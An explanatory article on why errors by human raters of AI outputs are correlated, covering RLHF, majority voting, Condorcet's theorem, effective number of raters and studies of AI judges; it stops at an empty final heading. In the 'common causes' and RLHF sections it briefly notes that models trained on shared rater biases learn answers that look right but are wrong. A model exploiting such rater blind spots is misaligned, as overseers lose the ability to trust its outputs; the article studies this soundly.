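# Common causes of correlated error among human raters of AI outputs

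## Why AI developers ask several people to judge the same output

Companies that build AI systems pay raters (also called annotators, labelers or evaluators) to judge what those systems produce. A rater may pick the better of two answers to the same question, score a single answer, or mark it as correct or harmful. Developers use these judgments to train models and to decide whether a new model is better than the old one. Any one rater can misread an answer, get tired or guess, so developers often show the same output to several raters from a larger pool and use the majority verdict or the average score.

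Asking several people to judge the same output helps only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. Raters' errors are correlated when they are wrong on the same items more often than would happen by chance, given their individual error rates. When errors are strongly correlated, raters can unanimously choose the wrong answer, and developers can't detect the mistake from the votes alone.

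### From the rater's screen to the trained model

Developers use many ratings in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides this method into four steps. First, raters rank a language model's outputs. Second, the developer combines the judgments wherever several raters judged the same output. Third, the developer uses the results to train a reward model, which scores any output by predicting what raters would prefer. Fourth, the developer trains the language model further so that it is more likely to produce high-scoring outputs.

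In one comparison from Anthropic-HH, a widely used public dataset of human preferences, a user says board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other activities. One answer suggests board games again, and the other suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together. The dataset records the board-games answer as the better one. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) cites this as a clear case of mislabeling.

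Suppose a developer now shows that pair to three raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' handbook, gives this number for each pair, at a cost of $2 to $5 per comparison. If one rater picks the board games, the developer can go with the other two. The handbook also describes a stricter rule, which discards pairs with less than 70 percent agreement. Two out of three is 67 percent, so with three raters the rule keeps only unanimous pairs. This keeps one rater's mistake out of the training data, but not a mistake that all three raters make.

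Developers train the reward model on the surviving pairs. For each pair, training aims to reduce the penalty −log σ(a − b), where a is the score of the answer the raters preferred, b is the score of the answer they rejected, and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. If the reward model scores the sensible answer one point above the board-games answer, the penalty is 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a reversed one. Training on the reversed label pushes the score of the board-games answer up relative to the sensible one.

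A developer can also keep the pairs that raters disagree on and fit the reward model to the raters' average preference, a method that *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out formally. For a single pair, a two-to-one split then pulls the two scores toward a gap of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), while a unanimous vote pulls them apart without limit, even if all the raters are wrong.

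In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. One bad label among the 100,000 to 500,000 pairs that the handbook describes has very little effect, but a mistake repeated across many pairs has more. If raters regularly favor some irrelevant feature of an answer, the reward model learns to reward that feature and the language model learns to produce it. Direct Preference Optimization, a newer method, trains on the pairs without a reward model, so it learns from the same mistaken labels.

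Developers compare two models by asking raters to choose between their answers and counting the wins. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) extends its doubts about preference data to this kind of evaluation. Developers also use human labels to test automated judges, which are language models that grade outputs in place of people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts these judges' agreement with humans at 85 to 90 percent, at a tenth of the cost. Because the agreement figure measures how closely a judge matches human labels, a judge that repeats an error the raters share scores higher than one that avoids it.

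### Error and disagreement

An error is a judgment that departs from a stated standard, such as the true answer or the developer's written criterion. A disagreement is a difference between raters' judgments, and either can occur without the other.

If a chatbot gives 418 as the product of 17 and 24, a rater who marks the answer correct has made an error, however the other raters judge it, because the product is 408. If only one of three raters accepts the answer, the raters disagree, but if all three accept it, they make three errors without any disagreement.

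Disagreement is harder to interpret when raters judge whether a joke is offensive. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of a hate-speech dataset with three raters per post, acknowledges that three are too few to tell whether a dissenting rater misread the post or has a different threshold for what counts as hateful. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) allows for both possibilities. In one version of its model, each rater has a personal truth about each item, and an error is a judgment that the same rater rejects on later review. By that standard, two raters can disagree about whether the joke is offensive without either being wrong. But if they are asked whether most people in their country would find it offensive, they can be wrong, because that question has a factual answer.

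Raters can all make the same error by correctly following a guideline that favors an unhelpful answer. Suppose someone asks how many milliliters are in a teaspoon of cough syrup. One answer gives the number, and the other only recommends asking a pharmacist. If the guideline tells raters to prefer the more cautious answer to any medical question, every careful rater will choose the second answer, even though the user needed the number.

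Developers have not settled on one standard for such cases. As Coyne recounts, the OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from 2022, wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected raters partly for agreement with themselves. By that standard, a rater errs by departing from what the developers would have said. Anthropic's researchers, in the same year, mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne reads as treating the raters' judgments as independent evidence. He also describes giving a representative group of raters the authority to decide how a system should behave. Their decision would then be the standard, which leaves little for them to get wrong. Whether the cough-syrup votes were a shared error therefore depends on which standard is used.

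Much of the disagreement in real data seems not to be error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which over 30 percent of the examples contained disagreement, and plain error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Yeh and colleagues had three raters rejudge 160 comparisons from Anthropic-HH. They found that mislabeling explained 64 percent of the cases in which eight reward models and a majority of the new raters all rejected the original label, but 2 percent of the cases in which the new raters disagreed with one another. Those disagreements usually came from different thresholds, different criteria or questions of taste. Even a shared criterion can be read differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another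 actionable.

The samples in that exercise were small, and its check on the old labels was itself a majority vote. Even so, counting disagreements seems a poor substitute for counting errors. Agreement statistics, which developers often cite as a sign of quality, don't detect errors that the whole panel shares.

### Random and systematic error

Averaging several raters' scores reduces the errors that are independent between raters, but not the errors they share. Suppose an answer deserves 6 out of 10 by the developer's criterion. Each rater's score is then 6 + b + e, where b is an error all the raters share and e is that rater's own error, unrelated to anyone else's. If e has a standard deviation of 2 points, its average over n raters has a standard deviation of 2/√n, which is 1 point with four raters and 0.4 with twenty-five. Averaging does not change b. If every rater gives one point too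 many for a confident tone, twenty-five raters will average about 7, and the precision of that average will make the wrong score look well founded.

Random variation in ratings is common enough to justify paying several people to judge the same output. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found that about 20 percent of the pairs of closely similar prompts they compared received scores at least 15 points apart. But raters have to give an answer even when they have no opinion, and Ghafouri and colleagues warn that averaging recovers a true signal only if raters understand the question in the same way, hold stable views about it, and use an interface that does not distort their answers.

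Chew and colleagues attribute rating errors to the item, the rater, or the moment. An item may confuse anyone, such as "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where either the bird or the cage might be the talker. A rater may lack medical knowledge or be strict by habit, or may be tired or distracted at the time. Averaging several people's ratings is effective at reducing errors from tiredness or distraction. It reduces errors from raters' habits only if those habits differ across the panel, since the average of ten equally strict ratings is just as strict. Adding raters does not help when the item itself leads everyone to the same wrong answer.

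They fitted this model to 500 items on which four raters judged whether one sentence follows from another. Error varied most between items, with a variance of 0.55, against 0.09 between raters and 0.05 between rounds of rating. Four raters are few for estimating how much raters differ. The analysis also counted departures from the consensus label as errors, so it would treat a mistake that nearly all the raters made as a correct answer.

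### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. The theorem has two conditions:

- Each voter has the same probability of being right, and that probability is above one half.
- The voters are right or wrong independently of one another.

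Under these conditions, the majority of an odd-numbered group becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability that approaches 1. Each vote is like a toss of a coin weighted toward the right answer, and with more tosses, it becomes more likely that most of them land on the weighted side.

Take five raters who are each right 70 percent of the time. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are right. Ten different sets of three raters could be the correct ones, and five different sets of four, which gives

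10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

The panel is right 83.7 percent of the time, a gain of almost 14 points over a single rater.

A majority vote is more accurate than a single rater only if each rater is right more than half the time and the raters' errors are at least partly independent. If five independent raters are each right only 30 percent of the time on a type of item, their majority is right 16.3 percent of the time. If each is right 70 percent of the time but they always succeed and fail together, the panel is also right 70 percent of the time, and the developer gains no accuracy by paying for the other four. Real panels usually fall somewhere between full independence and full dependence. The effective number of raters measures where a panel falls, by giving the number of independent raters who would average out error as well as the actual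 panel does.

The theorem also applies only when the question has a correct answer. Coyne therefore accepts majority verdicts on objective facts, but he prefers to keep the percentage of votes when the question is what a community thinks, because the developer then wants to know how opinion is spread. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises the related problem that it is unclear what a combined preference label measures when several answers to a prompt are acceptable.

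### Common causes

Engineers face the independence problem with backup equipment. A server with two power supplies keeps running when one fails. If each supply fails on one day in 1,000, independently of the other, both fail on the same day only once in a million days. But if both plug into one socket that fails on one day in 10,000, the server loses power about a hundred times as often as that calculation implies. The socket is a common cause, a single factor that makes several components fail together.

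Raters can make correlated errors without ever meeting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that votes are not necessarily statistically independent just because no voter influences another. Secret ballots prevent influence, but the voters may still have heard the same misleading witness, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room. The resulting correlation is usually positive. If one voter is wrong, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too. Keeping raters apart therefore stops them from influencing each other but does little to prevent errors that have other common causes.

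Several features of rating work may lead raters to make the same mistakes. Raters learn the task from the same guidelines, training examples and screening tests, so a bad rule can affect all of them. Those who work for the same employer face the same pay rules and feedback, which may reward the same shortcuts. Raters who consult the same AI model can copy the same wrong answer. People with similar education, language or culture may overlook the same things. Most raters in a pool can't detect some technical errors, such as a subtle bug in a long program. And because RLHF trains models to produce answers that raters approve of, it can lead to wrong answers that look right to almost every rater.

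## How shared errors limit what extra raters add

A panel of raters is less independent when the average correlation between two raters' errors, written ρ (rho), is higher. ρ is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly.

### The effective number of raters

Suppose k raters score the same answers, and each rater's error has variance σ² (the square of its standard deviation). The error of their average score then has variance

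σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

If the raters are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/k. For a correlated panel, the effective number of raters, n_eff, is the value that makes σ²/n_eff equal to the expression above:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

When ρ is 0.2, five raters average out as much error as 5/1.8 = 2.8 independent raters would, and twenty raters average out as much as 20/4.8 = 4.2 would. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, which is 5 in this case, so even a thousand raters from this pool average out slightly less error than five independent raters would.

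The scoring example from the previous section shows why this ceiling exists. Each rater's error had a shared part, b, and a personal part, e, and e had a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose b varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 1 point. The shared variance is then 1 and the personal variance is 4, so a fifth of the total is shared and ρ is 0.2. Averaging five raters' scores reduces the personal variance from 4 to 0.8, and averaging twenty reduces it to 0.2, but the shared variance stays at 1 however many raters the developer adds.

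| Correlation (ρ) | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters | 20 raters | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | none |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 10.3 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

Even a weak correlation between raters' errors makes a large panel much less informative. At ρ = 0.05, three raters provide almost as much information as three independent raters, but twenty provide only about as much as ten.

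Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, author of the 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*, and applies it to panels of AI models that grade answers. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached it by asking how much a decision maker learns from several experts whose estimates contain related errors. They focused particularly on normally distributed errors and found that the ceilings tend to be "remarkably low".

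The formula leaves out any error that is the same on every item. If all the raters give every answer one point too many, the extra point doesn't vary, so it doesn't affect ρ. It cancels when a developer compares two answers scored by the same panel, but not when the developer checks an answer against a fixed pass mark.

The formula describes the variance of an average, but many developers take a majority vote instead. The accuracy of a majority vote depends on how the errors are spread across items, which a single correlation doesn't describe.

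### Items that are hard for everyone

Software engineers ran into this problem with N-version programming, a method meant to make software more reliable. Separate programmers write programs to the same specification, and the computer uses the output that most of the programs produce. In a NASA memorandum, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out how much this should help if some inputs cause trouble for many programmers. For each input, they defined the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. They called this an intensity function, but later researchers describe it in terms of an input's difficulty.

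For a pool of raters, the difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a rater drawn from the pool judges item x wrongly. Suppose a developer draws two raters at random and keeps them apart. On item x, both are wrong with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all items, the chance that both are wrong is the average of θ², which is larger than the square of the average of θ whenever θ varies. The difference is the variance of θ. Dividing it by the variance of a single right-or-wrong judgment gives the correlation:

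ρ = Var(θ) / (m(1 − m)),

where m is the average error rate. Raters who never communicate therefore have uncorrelated errors only if every item is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee proved the same condition for programs and thought it unlikely to hold in most applications.

Raters can have a low error rate and still make highly correlated errors. If they are all wrong on the same 1 percent of items and right on the rest, the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 1 and a second rater adds nothing. By contrast, errors are uncorrelated if each rater independently has a 30 percent chance of being wrong on every item.

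Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the project with each other. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 percent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their separate failure rates if failures were independent.

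Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' understanding. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so they didn't come from one teacher or one group of friends. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

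Writing a program is different from judging an answer, so we can't use the tenfold excess to estimate how strongly raters' errors correlate. The experiment is still good evidence that working separately isn't enough to make people's errors independent, even when they rarely make any.

### Majority votes on easy and hard items

Suppose raters are right 80 percent of the time on four fifths of the items and 30 percent of the time on the remaining fifth. Their average accuracy is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 70 percent, the same as in the earlier jury example. Two raters are both wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.13, whereas independent errors would give 0.3² = 0.09. Dividing the difference of 0.04 by 0.3 × 0.7 gives a correlation of about 0.19 between their errors.

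| Panel size | Majority right on easy items | Majority right on hard items | Majority right overall | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 78.6% | 83.7% |
| 13 | 99.3% | 6.2% | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 80.0% | 100.0% |

A panel of five is right 78.6 percent of the time, about 5 points less than if errors were independent, because its raters find the same items hard. This gap grows with panel size. Accuracy peaks at 80.7 percent with thirteen raters, then falls toward 80 percent, the share of easy items. A panel of thirteen is already almost always right on the easy items, so adding raters mostly makes it right less often on the hard ones.

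Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in software. In one of their hypothetical cases, a system of seven program versions failed less often than any larger system. In another, 60 percent of the programs failed on a small set of inputs and none failed on the rest, and each added version made the system less reliable. They also proved that if no input causes more than half of the programmers' versions to fail, a majority vote is on average at least as reliable as a single program.

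Even when extra raters help, the gain can be much smaller than it would be if their errors were independent. Eckhardt and Lee considered a pool of programs that each fail about once in 5,000 uses, and assumed that at least nine tenths would handle any given input correctly. Using five versions reduced failures about a hundredfold, but if failures were independent, it would have reduced them more than a hundred thousandfold. Eckhardt and Lee had little data on how difficulty varies in practice, so these figures illustrate the mathematics and don't estimate the reliability of real software.

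Two pools of raters can have the same average accuracy and the same ρ but very different majority-vote accuracy. Suppose the raters in a second pool are always right on 31 percent of items and right 57 percent of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is again 70 percent and ρ is 0.19, so n_eff is the same as in the first pool at every panel size. With five raters, the second pool does worse than the first, at 74.4 percent. With 101, it is right about 95 percent of the time, and its accuracy keeps rising toward 100 percent as the panel grows because its raters are more likely to be right than wrong on every item.

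For this reason, n_eff is a poor predictor of how accurate a large panel's vote will be. In the first pool, five raters have an n_eff of 2.8, and their vote is right 78.6 percent of the time, close to the 78.4 percent that three independent raters would reach. However many raters are added, n_eff in that pool approaches a ceiling of 5.25. Five independent raters would be right 83.7 percent of the time, but the pool's vote never reaches that accuracy. Eckhardt and Lee similarly doubted earlier models that tried to describe all coincident failures with a single correlation. Kohli calculates n_eff but simulates the accuracy of majority votes separately.

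### Difficulty, direction and influence

Errors can be correlated because an item is hard for everyone, something pulls raters toward the same wrong answer, or raters influence one another. These causes often occur together, but they harm the ratings in different ways.

Suppose raters are asked which of five lines in a program contains a bug, and only 40 percent find it. If the others are guessing, about 15 percent choose each of the four wrong lines. A large panel's most common answer is then correct, and the developer can see from the scattered votes that the item is hard. If 45 percent of the raters instead choose the same wrong line because it looks unusual, the most common answer is wrong and the votes look more settled. The difficulty function is 0.6 in both cases because it is the share of raters who are wrong, whichever wrong answer they choose.

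When there are only two options, raters who find an item too hard and guess are right half the time, and so is a majority vote among them. The hard items in the 80/20 example, where accuracy is 30 percent, must therefore mislead raters, and a panel would do better on them if its members ignored the content and guessed.

With scores, unlike votes, an item's difficulty alone does not correlate raters' errors if they are equally likely to be too high or too low. Some raters may score a hard item far too high and others far too low, but these errors tend to cancel. Errors are correlated when something pushes raters in the same direction, as when every rater adds points for a confident tone on some answers.

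Kohli's study gives some idea of how to separate shared difficulty from shared direction, although its nine judges were AI models. Each model separately judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their majority vote was less accurate than it would have been if their errors had been independent. Shared difficulty explained only 7 percent of that shortfall on one dataset, and between 13 and 34 percent across three datasets when items were divided more finely by difficulty. Kohli measured difficulty by how much human raters disagreed about an item, which may miss what makes an item hard for a language model. But there were also signs of a shared direction. On items that all nine models got wrong, about half of the errors were wrong "contradiction" labels, although that label was correct for only 16.5 percent of the items in the dataset.

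Raters who influence each other can make correlated errors even when all items are equally hard and none is misleading. If a second rater copies the first one's verdict 20 percent of the time and otherwise judges independently with the same accuracy, the correlation between their errors is 0.2. If the first of three raters clicks the wrong button and the other two see that vote and copy it, the panel is unanimously wrong. A new panel would probably judge that item correctly, but it wouldn't help with a misleading item.

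### Raters who rely on the same cues

Raters often can't observe directly whether an answer is correct, so they infer it from cues, which are features they can see. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, built a mathematical model of how this leads people to similar judgments. In the model, each person's score is a weighted average of the available cues plus random noise. Everyone sees all the cues, and each person's weights add up to 1. Five factors determine how strongly two people's scores correlate:

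- **Correlation between cues:** scores agree more when the cues tend to point the same way.
- **Number of cues:** scores agree more when there are more cues, if everything else stays the same.
- **Similarity of weights:** scores agree more when both people consider the same cues important.
- **Unevenness of weights:** scores agree less when each person relies heavily on a few cues, because they may choose different ones.
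- **Noise:** scores agree less when people apply their own weights inconsistently.

If two raters are equally noisy and weight the cues equally unevenly, the correlation r between their scores is

r = [c + (1 − c)O] / ([c + (1 − c)S] × (1 + δ)).

Here c is the correlation between any two cues. O is the overlap between two raters' weights, calculated by multiplying their weights on each cue and adding the products. S is the sum of one rater's squared weights, and δ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the score without noise.

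If one rater judges whether an answer is correct only by its length and another only by its confidence, O is 0 and S is 1. Without noise, the correlation between their scores (r) equals the correlation between length and confidence (c). If long answers are usually confident too, with a correlation of 0.6, the raters' scores also correlate at 0.6, even though they share no criterion.

Most raters would use all three cues. Suppose one rater gives length, fluency and confidence weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. O is then 0.21 and S is 0.46. With δ at 0.25, their scores correlate at 0.37 if the cues are unrelated and at 0.70 if the cues correlate at 0.6. Although the two raters have nearly opposite priorities, giving them identical weights in the second case would raise the correlation only from 0.70 to 0.80.

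Broomell and Budescu found the same thing more generally by comparing how fast r changes with each factor. Over most of the possible values, the correlation between cues affected r more than how similar or uneven the weights were, and the difference grew with the number of cues. When cues are highly correlated, it matters little which ones a person relies on most.

Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 fantasy-baseball players, who estimated the worth of unnamed professionals from four or five statistics. The players were in four groups, each with a different set of statistics. Agreement was highest (0.88) in the group whose statistics were most strongly correlated (0.74), and lowest (0.61) in the group whose statistics were least correlated (0.27). Of the other two groups, the one with a correlation of 0.49 between its statistics agreed more than the one with a correlation of 0.61.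 The model predicted that reversal, and its predictions were within 0.08 of the observed values. However, they estimated the weights and noise from the same people's judgments, so the test is better evidence that the formula fits the data than that anyone could predict agreement in advance.

The model describes correlation between judgments, not between errors. Two raters who always give the correct score agree perfectly and make no errors. Broomell and Budescu therefore calculated the minimum agreement that the accuracy of the cues would require by itself. In their examples with eight cues, r was always at least halfway between that minimum and perfect agreement.

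How much of the agreement is shared error depends on how well the cues predict correctness. On school-level arithmetic, a fluent, confident explanation may be a reasonable sign of a correct answer. On a question about a rare drug interaction, a wrong answer can be just as long, fluent and confident as a right one. If the three cues are unrelated to correctness on such questions, the raters' errors are at least as correlated as their scores, because all the raters respond to the same irrelevant features and overlook the same relevant ones.

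Another cue helps little if it usually accompanies the existing ones. Broomell and Budescu found that an extra judge generally improves a group more than an extra cue, and that when cues are strongly correlated, a new one can make the group slightly less effective. If developers also ask raters to consider formatting, and long answers tend to be neatly formatted, the raters gain little information beyond what they already had from length. Running the code or checking a reliable source gives them evidence that doesn't depend on how the answer is written.

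People who use a panel's verdict may not notice that its members relied on related cues. In three studies, Budescu and Yu (2007), in *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors*, found that decision makers' confidence depended on how much their advisers agreed, but not on how correlated the advisers' cues were. Advisers agree more when their cues are strongly correlated. A developer who reacts the same way will therefore be most confident in a panel's verdict when the same long, fluent answer has impressed all the raters.

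## How correlated error is detected and measured

Developers can measure how often raters agree without knowing the right answers, but measuring how often they are wrong together requires a standard from outside the panel to identify which judgments are wrong.

### Why agreement doesn't show accuracy

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, is

κ = (p − q) / (1 − q),

where p is the share of items on which they agree and q is the share on which they would agree by chance, if each gave the same mix of verdicts in random order. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and also handles larger panels, missing ratings and graded scores. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and are close to 0 for agreement no better than chance.

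In the table below, four raters mark ten answers as right (R) or wrong (W). Each rater makes two mistakes, shown in bold.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Kappa with A | Alpha with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | R | R | R | R | R | W | W | W | W | W | | |
| Rater A | R | R | R | R | **W** | **R** | W | W | W | W | | |
| Rater B | R | R | R | **W** | R | W | **R** | W | W | W | 0.20 | 0.24 |
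| Rater C | R | R | R | **W** | R | **R** | W | W | W | W | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Rater D | R | R | R | R | **W** | **R** | W | W | W | W | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All four raters are 80 percent accurate, but the other three agree with A more when they share more of A's mistakes. A rater who made no mistakes would have a kappa of only 0.60 with A, so a developer who hired raters by their agreement with A would choose D over someone who is always right.

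The rate at which two raters disagree isn't enough to determine whether their errors are correlated. If they answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong with probability m, and their errors have correlation ρ, they disagree on a share 2m(1 − m)(1 − ρ) of the items. Raters who are each wrong 10 percent of the time, independently, disagree on 18 percent of items, and so do raters who are each wrong 30 percent of the time with a ρ of 0.57.

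Low agreement isn't good evidence of inaccuracy either. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), three trained raters scored each of more than 5,000 AI outputs on qualities such as completeness and faithfulness. Alpha averaged only 0.28, yet the raters' average accuracy was 91 percent when measured against a more expert team's scores for 210 of the outputs. Chance-corrected statistics such as alpha and kappa can be low when most outputs get the same score. If two raters each give the top mark to 95 percent of answers, they would match 90.5 percent of the time by chance, so matching 92 percent of the time gives a kappa of 0.16.

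In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) studied 15 trained raters of news summaries, most of them machine-written. Pairs of raters gave identical scores for factual accuracy 68.5 percent of the time, but weighted kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that penalizes large differences more than small ones, was 0.50. It was as low as 0.31 for coherence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute these low values to skewed scores.

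### Measuring errors against an outside standard

Kohli's study of nine AI judges shows how to measure correlated error when a standard is available. It had five steps:

1. Kohli took 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, a language-understanding dataset, each with labels from 100 people. The label that most people chose served as the truth.
2. Nine models from seven developers labeled every pair. For each model, Kohli recorded a 1 where it was wrong and a 0 where it was right. This list of 1,000 digits is the model's error vector.
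3. For each of the 36 possible pairs of models, Kohli calculated phi, the correlation between their error vectors.
4. Kohli averaged the 36 values and used the average as ρ in the formula for the effective number of raters.
5. Kohli simulated a panel with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, and compared its accuracy with the real panel's.

Phi compares how often two models are wrong together with how often this would happen by chance:

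φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' separate error rates, and p₁₂ is the share of items on which both are wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong on 31.7 percent of the items and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 32.4 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10 percent. Their phi was 0.603, the highest of any pair, so both were wrong on about 23 percent.

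The average phi was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. A second calculation, which doesn't assume that all pairs are equally correlated, gave 2.16. The simulated independent panel was correct about 94 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the real panel.

For the simulation, Kohli divided the items into three levels of difficulty and estimated each model's error pattern separately at each level. Kohli also shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, which kept the error rates the same but removed any other link between the models. The average phi fell to 0.060, and none of 10,000 shuffles came close to 0.391.

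Unanimous votes were much less reliable than independence would imply. All nine models chose the same label for 319 items, and that label was wrong for 29 of them, or 9.1 percent. With independent errors, about 0.02 percent of unanimous votes would be wrong.

The effective number of judges was similar on other tasks, at 2.35 and 2.48 on two more datasets and 1.99 on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers. Asking the models to reason step by step on the MNLI items raised the average phi to 0.456. Using only the most accurate model from each developer left seven judges with an effective number of 1.93, so choosing judges from different companies did not make their errors independent.

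The MNLI standard is open to question because some sentences can be read in more than one way. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that in such cases, agreement with a single combined human label is an unreliable measure of an AI judge. In one test of toxicity ratings, the AI judge that ranked first by this measure did 30 percent worse than another judge once human raters could mark every answer they found reasonable.

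Some of the shared errors in Kohli's study may therefore be defensible answers. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, and on 22 of these, no label had the support of half the people. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. Ambiguity also doesn't account for the correlated errors on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers.

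### The comparison with human raters

Kohli also estimates that ten human raters are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.08 to 0.16. Kohli suggests that the severe loss of independence is specific to AI judges. Because of the method used, these estimates are a poor guide to how correlated real panels are.

For each item, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the pooled votes, without tracking which person gave each one, and scored them against the majority vote in the same pool. As with the consensus labels in Chew and colleagues' study, a mistake that most people make counts as the right answer, so it can't appear in the estimate.

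Pooling the votes also hides groups of raters who make the same mistakes. For example, a pool might have three equal groups, each of which misunderstands a different fifth of the items, always gets those wrong, and gets the rest right. The pool's majority would then be right on every item. Ten labels drawn at random for each item would give an effective number of 4.0, the bottom of Kohli's range. But if a developer hired all ten raters from one group, they would all be wrong on the same items, and the effective number would be 1.

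The comparison also favors people because their votes set the standard. If a sentence has two reasonable readings, the one most people prefer counts as right, and nine models that choose the other reading count as making nine shared errors. The human figures do capture the correlation that arises because the population is more divided on some items than on others, but the figures are weak evidence that human raters' errors are more independent than those of AI judges.

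### Human panels and more careful judgments

A better test would record each person's verdict on each item and check it against an answer established by other means, such as running a program. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used a separate team of experts, which is closer to this than using the raters' own majority verdict. If their 91 percent accuracy figure applies to individual raters, three raters with independent errors would all give the correct score about 75 percent of the time. All three gave the same score 81 percent of the time, which would imply a ρ of roughly 0.2.

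This estimate is very rough. The accuracy figure comes from 210 outputs and the agreement figure from the whole dataset, so the gap could be due to those outputs being easier or harder than the rest. The expert team also worked from the same guidelines, so any mistake the guidelines caused would count as a correct answer.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports a case where majority voting worked well. Three experts judged whether AI coding systems had met 365 requirements across 55 programming tasks. They first worked separately, then spent another 28.5 hours debating their differences until they agreed on every requirement. The table compares their original judgments with this consensus. Its last column shows how often the majority would be wrong if the experts made errors at the same rates but independently.

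| Coding system | Each expert's error rate | Majority's error rate | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 7.4%, 7.9%, 16.7% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-Pilot | 9.0%, 12.6%, 23.8% | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| OpenHands | 10.1%, 10.9%, 21.9% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

The majority vote made less than half as many errors as the average expert. For GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, the vote did almost as well as a panel whose errors were independent would have. This suggests that many of the experts' mistakes were individual, such as overlooking an error message that someone else noticed.

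But the three experts produced both the votes and the consensus used as the standard. If all three wrongly decided that a program worked, they had no disagreement to debate, so their mistake probably became part of the consensus. They had also discussed the basic criteria before they started, so they may have adopted the same wrong interpretation. Zhuge and colleagues acknowledge that the consensus probably still contains errors. The study is good evidence that a majority vote removes mistakes that at least one expert can point out to the others, but it can't measure mistakes that none of them recognized.

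### Estimating accuracy from the votes alone

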